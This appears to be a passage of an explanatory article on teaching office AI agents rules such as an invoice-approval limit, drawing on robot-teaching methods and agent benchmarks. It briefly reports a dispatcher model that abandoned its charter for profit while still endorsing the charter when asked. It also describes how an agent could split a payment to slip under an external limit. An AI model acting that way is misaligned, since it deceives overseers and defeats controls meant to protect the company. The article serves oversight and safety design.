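Stating the condition outright is the best-tested remedy. In AM-Bench, agents kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the task description included them. Liu and colleagues found that written rules outperformed recordings by 4.5 to 9.6 points when the rule was a hidden criterion, such as which items to select or which procedure to follow. An approval rule is a hidden criterion, so the clerk should write it down and use the recording to show the clicks. *LegacyWorld* (2026) uses a similar division in its tests, where a model reconstructs the procedure from a screen recording, while the parameters and the correct end state come from a separate specification.

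An agent can also apply a stated reason, such as "I approve these because we have a contract with the supplier and they're under 500 euros", to suppliers nobody has mentioned yet. Most robot arms taught by hand cannot use such a sentence, but *Masked IRL* (2025) describes an exception. In that system, a language model compares a demonstrated path with the shortest one to work out which object an instruction like "stay away" refers to.

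### Examples that differ where it matters

Varied demonstrations can distinguish between a robot's candidate frames if somebody can move every object that might matter. The clerk can do the same for supplier and amount with two more examples. Approving a 200-euro invoice from another supplier, Lind, eliminates both rules that mention Keller. Sending a 900-euro invoice from Keller to the purchasing manager eliminates "approve every invoice", leaving only an approval limit somewhere between 480 and 900 euros.

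Office work often has a second correct action, so a correct example can show an AI agent when not to take the first. For example, forwarding a 900-euro invoice shows the agent a case where it should not approve one. More demonstrations of a robot gripping balls could never rule out that it should grip any object.

Examples are still a slow way to teach a number. Even if each new invoice halved the remaining range, finding the limit to within 10 euros would take six more, whereas typing "500" takes a second. Also, no set of examples can vary everything. If Keller and Lind both have contracts with the company, the five invoices don't show whether a contract is necessary.

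The dispatcher experiment supports using contrasting examples, since a 2% share of them changed the models' choices. It also suggests checking them carefully, because a few wrongly approved invoices might have a similar effect. However, Baines and colleagues changed the training data, whereas a recorded workflow only adds to what an already trained model reads. For now, the idea that a few contrasting recordings would work as well there rests on analogy.

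### Questions based on competing rules

LIRA determines when to ask by calculating where each candidate frame would send the arm. An agent starts without a list of candidate rules, but it can write one. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, found that language models inferred rules about as well as people when software searched through several proposed rules, but notably worse when the models wrote a program directly. *BALAR* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of what the user might mean and chooses questions to narrow it.

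An invoice agent could check each invoice against every rule on its list. All four original rules approve a 300-euro invoice from Keller, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. The rules give different results for Novak's invoice, so the agent should stop and ask which one applies. This is better than asking "Shall I approve this one?" because the answer also covers later invoices.

The method is limited by what is on the list, so an agent that never considers contracts will not ask about them. Parab and colleagues identify proposing the rules as a main bottleneck. Worked examples may not fix this. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports that eight examples helped models form hypotheses mainly when the examples were as complex as the test problems.

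Waiting for an answer is easier in an office than on a production line, where a robot holding a part may block the whole cell. The agent should leave Novak's invoice unpaid until somebody answers, but it can process the others in the meantime. Researchers have tested rule search and clarifying questions in agents, but the idea of using disagreement between rules to trigger questions about a recorded workflow is borrowed from LIRA.

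### Checking what the agent has understood

A preview on a robot's screen is useful if the robot will do what the screen shows. An agent's correct summary of its skill is weak evidence that it will behave correctly, because the agent reads the skill as guidance and then chooses each action. Before acting on recorded rules in ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra picked the right rule from a multiple-choice list in 97% of computer tasks, but it completed only 58% of the tasks. After the dispatcher model switched from following its charter to pursuing profit, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked.

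People also overlook previews. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser tool that draws a diagram of the steps while the user demonstrates them. Only 2 of 12 participants noticed the diagram changing during the demonstration. Participants corrected the order of steps before running the workflow, but found other mistakes, such as wrong departure information for a trip, only in the results. It is probably better to show the preview after the recording, as *UI-Mate* (2026) does by turning the recording into named steps for the user to revise.

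The clerk should also ask for a trial run in which the agent prepares its decisions but pays nothing. The test invoices should be ones for which the likely rules lead to different decisions, just as a factory tests a robot by moving the fixture and leaving the bin in place. The comparison with factory testing is an analogy, but the difference between replayed and new tasks in ICLWorld shows why repeating the three original invoices would not be enough.

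### Limits outside the agent

A robot's safety controller can limit speed, force and space because it measures them itself and the learned movement cannot override it. In the office, the payment system could reject any approval over 500 euros from the agent's account. This works only if every payment goes through that check and the agent cannot change the limit. An agent that splits Novak's invoice into five payments of 460 euros would get past the limit unless the system also adds up payments to the same supplier.

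The payment system can enforce only what it records, so without a list of contracts it cannot check whether a contract covers a payment. The payment limit stops a large mistaken payment but not a smaller one booked to the wrong account, just as a robot can move safely and still put parts in the wrong place.

Huang and colleagues recorded when agents broke constraints, but did not compare runs with and without a system that blocked violations. Their results are a good reason not to rely on agents to guess restrictions. The idea that outside limits would help a taught agent is still only an analogy with industrial robotics, although companies have long restricted employees' accounts in the same way.

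### Testing again after a change

After reteaching a robot, a factory can repeat its tests because somebody knows what changed and the robot moves in much the same way each time. An agent's provider may update the model without the user noticing. Even an improvement to one part of an agent can have mixed effects. When Huang and colleagues switched the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw, success on incomplete tasks rose by 8.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but fell by 8.1 points for GPT-5.6-Sol.

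Agents are also inconsistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 40% of the incomplete tasks at least once in three attempts, but on only 11% in all three. One correct trial with Novak's invoice would therefore prove little about an agent's reliability.

The effect of a new screen layout depends on the tool. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) replays a demonstrated workflow and assumes the same machine and similar window layouts. In ICLWorld, the two strongest agents stayed within three points of their earlier success rates when the researchers moved the tasks to applications with a different layout and style.

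Retesting an agent at least takes little effort. The agent can process copies of 50 old invoices five times overnight, while every test on a robot takes a full cycle at the bench. The experiments show that changes can alter an agent's behaviour, but it is an open question whether such a test set catches the important errors.

### The invoices again

The clerk can adapt all six methods to prepare the agent for the fourth invoice. Suppose the company's actual rule is to approve invoices under 500 euros from suppliers with a contract and send all others to the purchasing manager.

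| What happens in the office | Method on the robot | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk lists the inputs and states the rule and the reason | Declared parameters | Tested: stated constraints and written rules help |
| The clerk adds the invoices for 200 and 900 euros | Varied demonstrations | Tested in training; an analogy for recorded workflows |
| The agent asks when the rules that fit disagree | Questions about frames | Parts tested separately; the combination is an analogy |
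| The clerk reads the skill and checks a trial run | Preview | Editing tested with 12 people; chosen test invoices are an analogy |
| The payment system rejects anything over 500 euros | Separate safety controller | Analogy |
| The company repeats the trial after an update | Reassessment | Effects of changes tested; the procedure is an analogy |

Novak's invoice for 2,300 euros is over the stated limit, so the agent should send it to the manager. If it tries to approve the invoice anyway, the payment system will stop it.

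The trial run should include a harder test, a later invoice from Novak for 300 euros. Novak has no contract, so the agent should send this invoice to the manager as well, but it can learn that only from the clerk's stated reason. The invoice is under the limit, so the payment system would allow it, and an agent following only the five examples would probably approve it.
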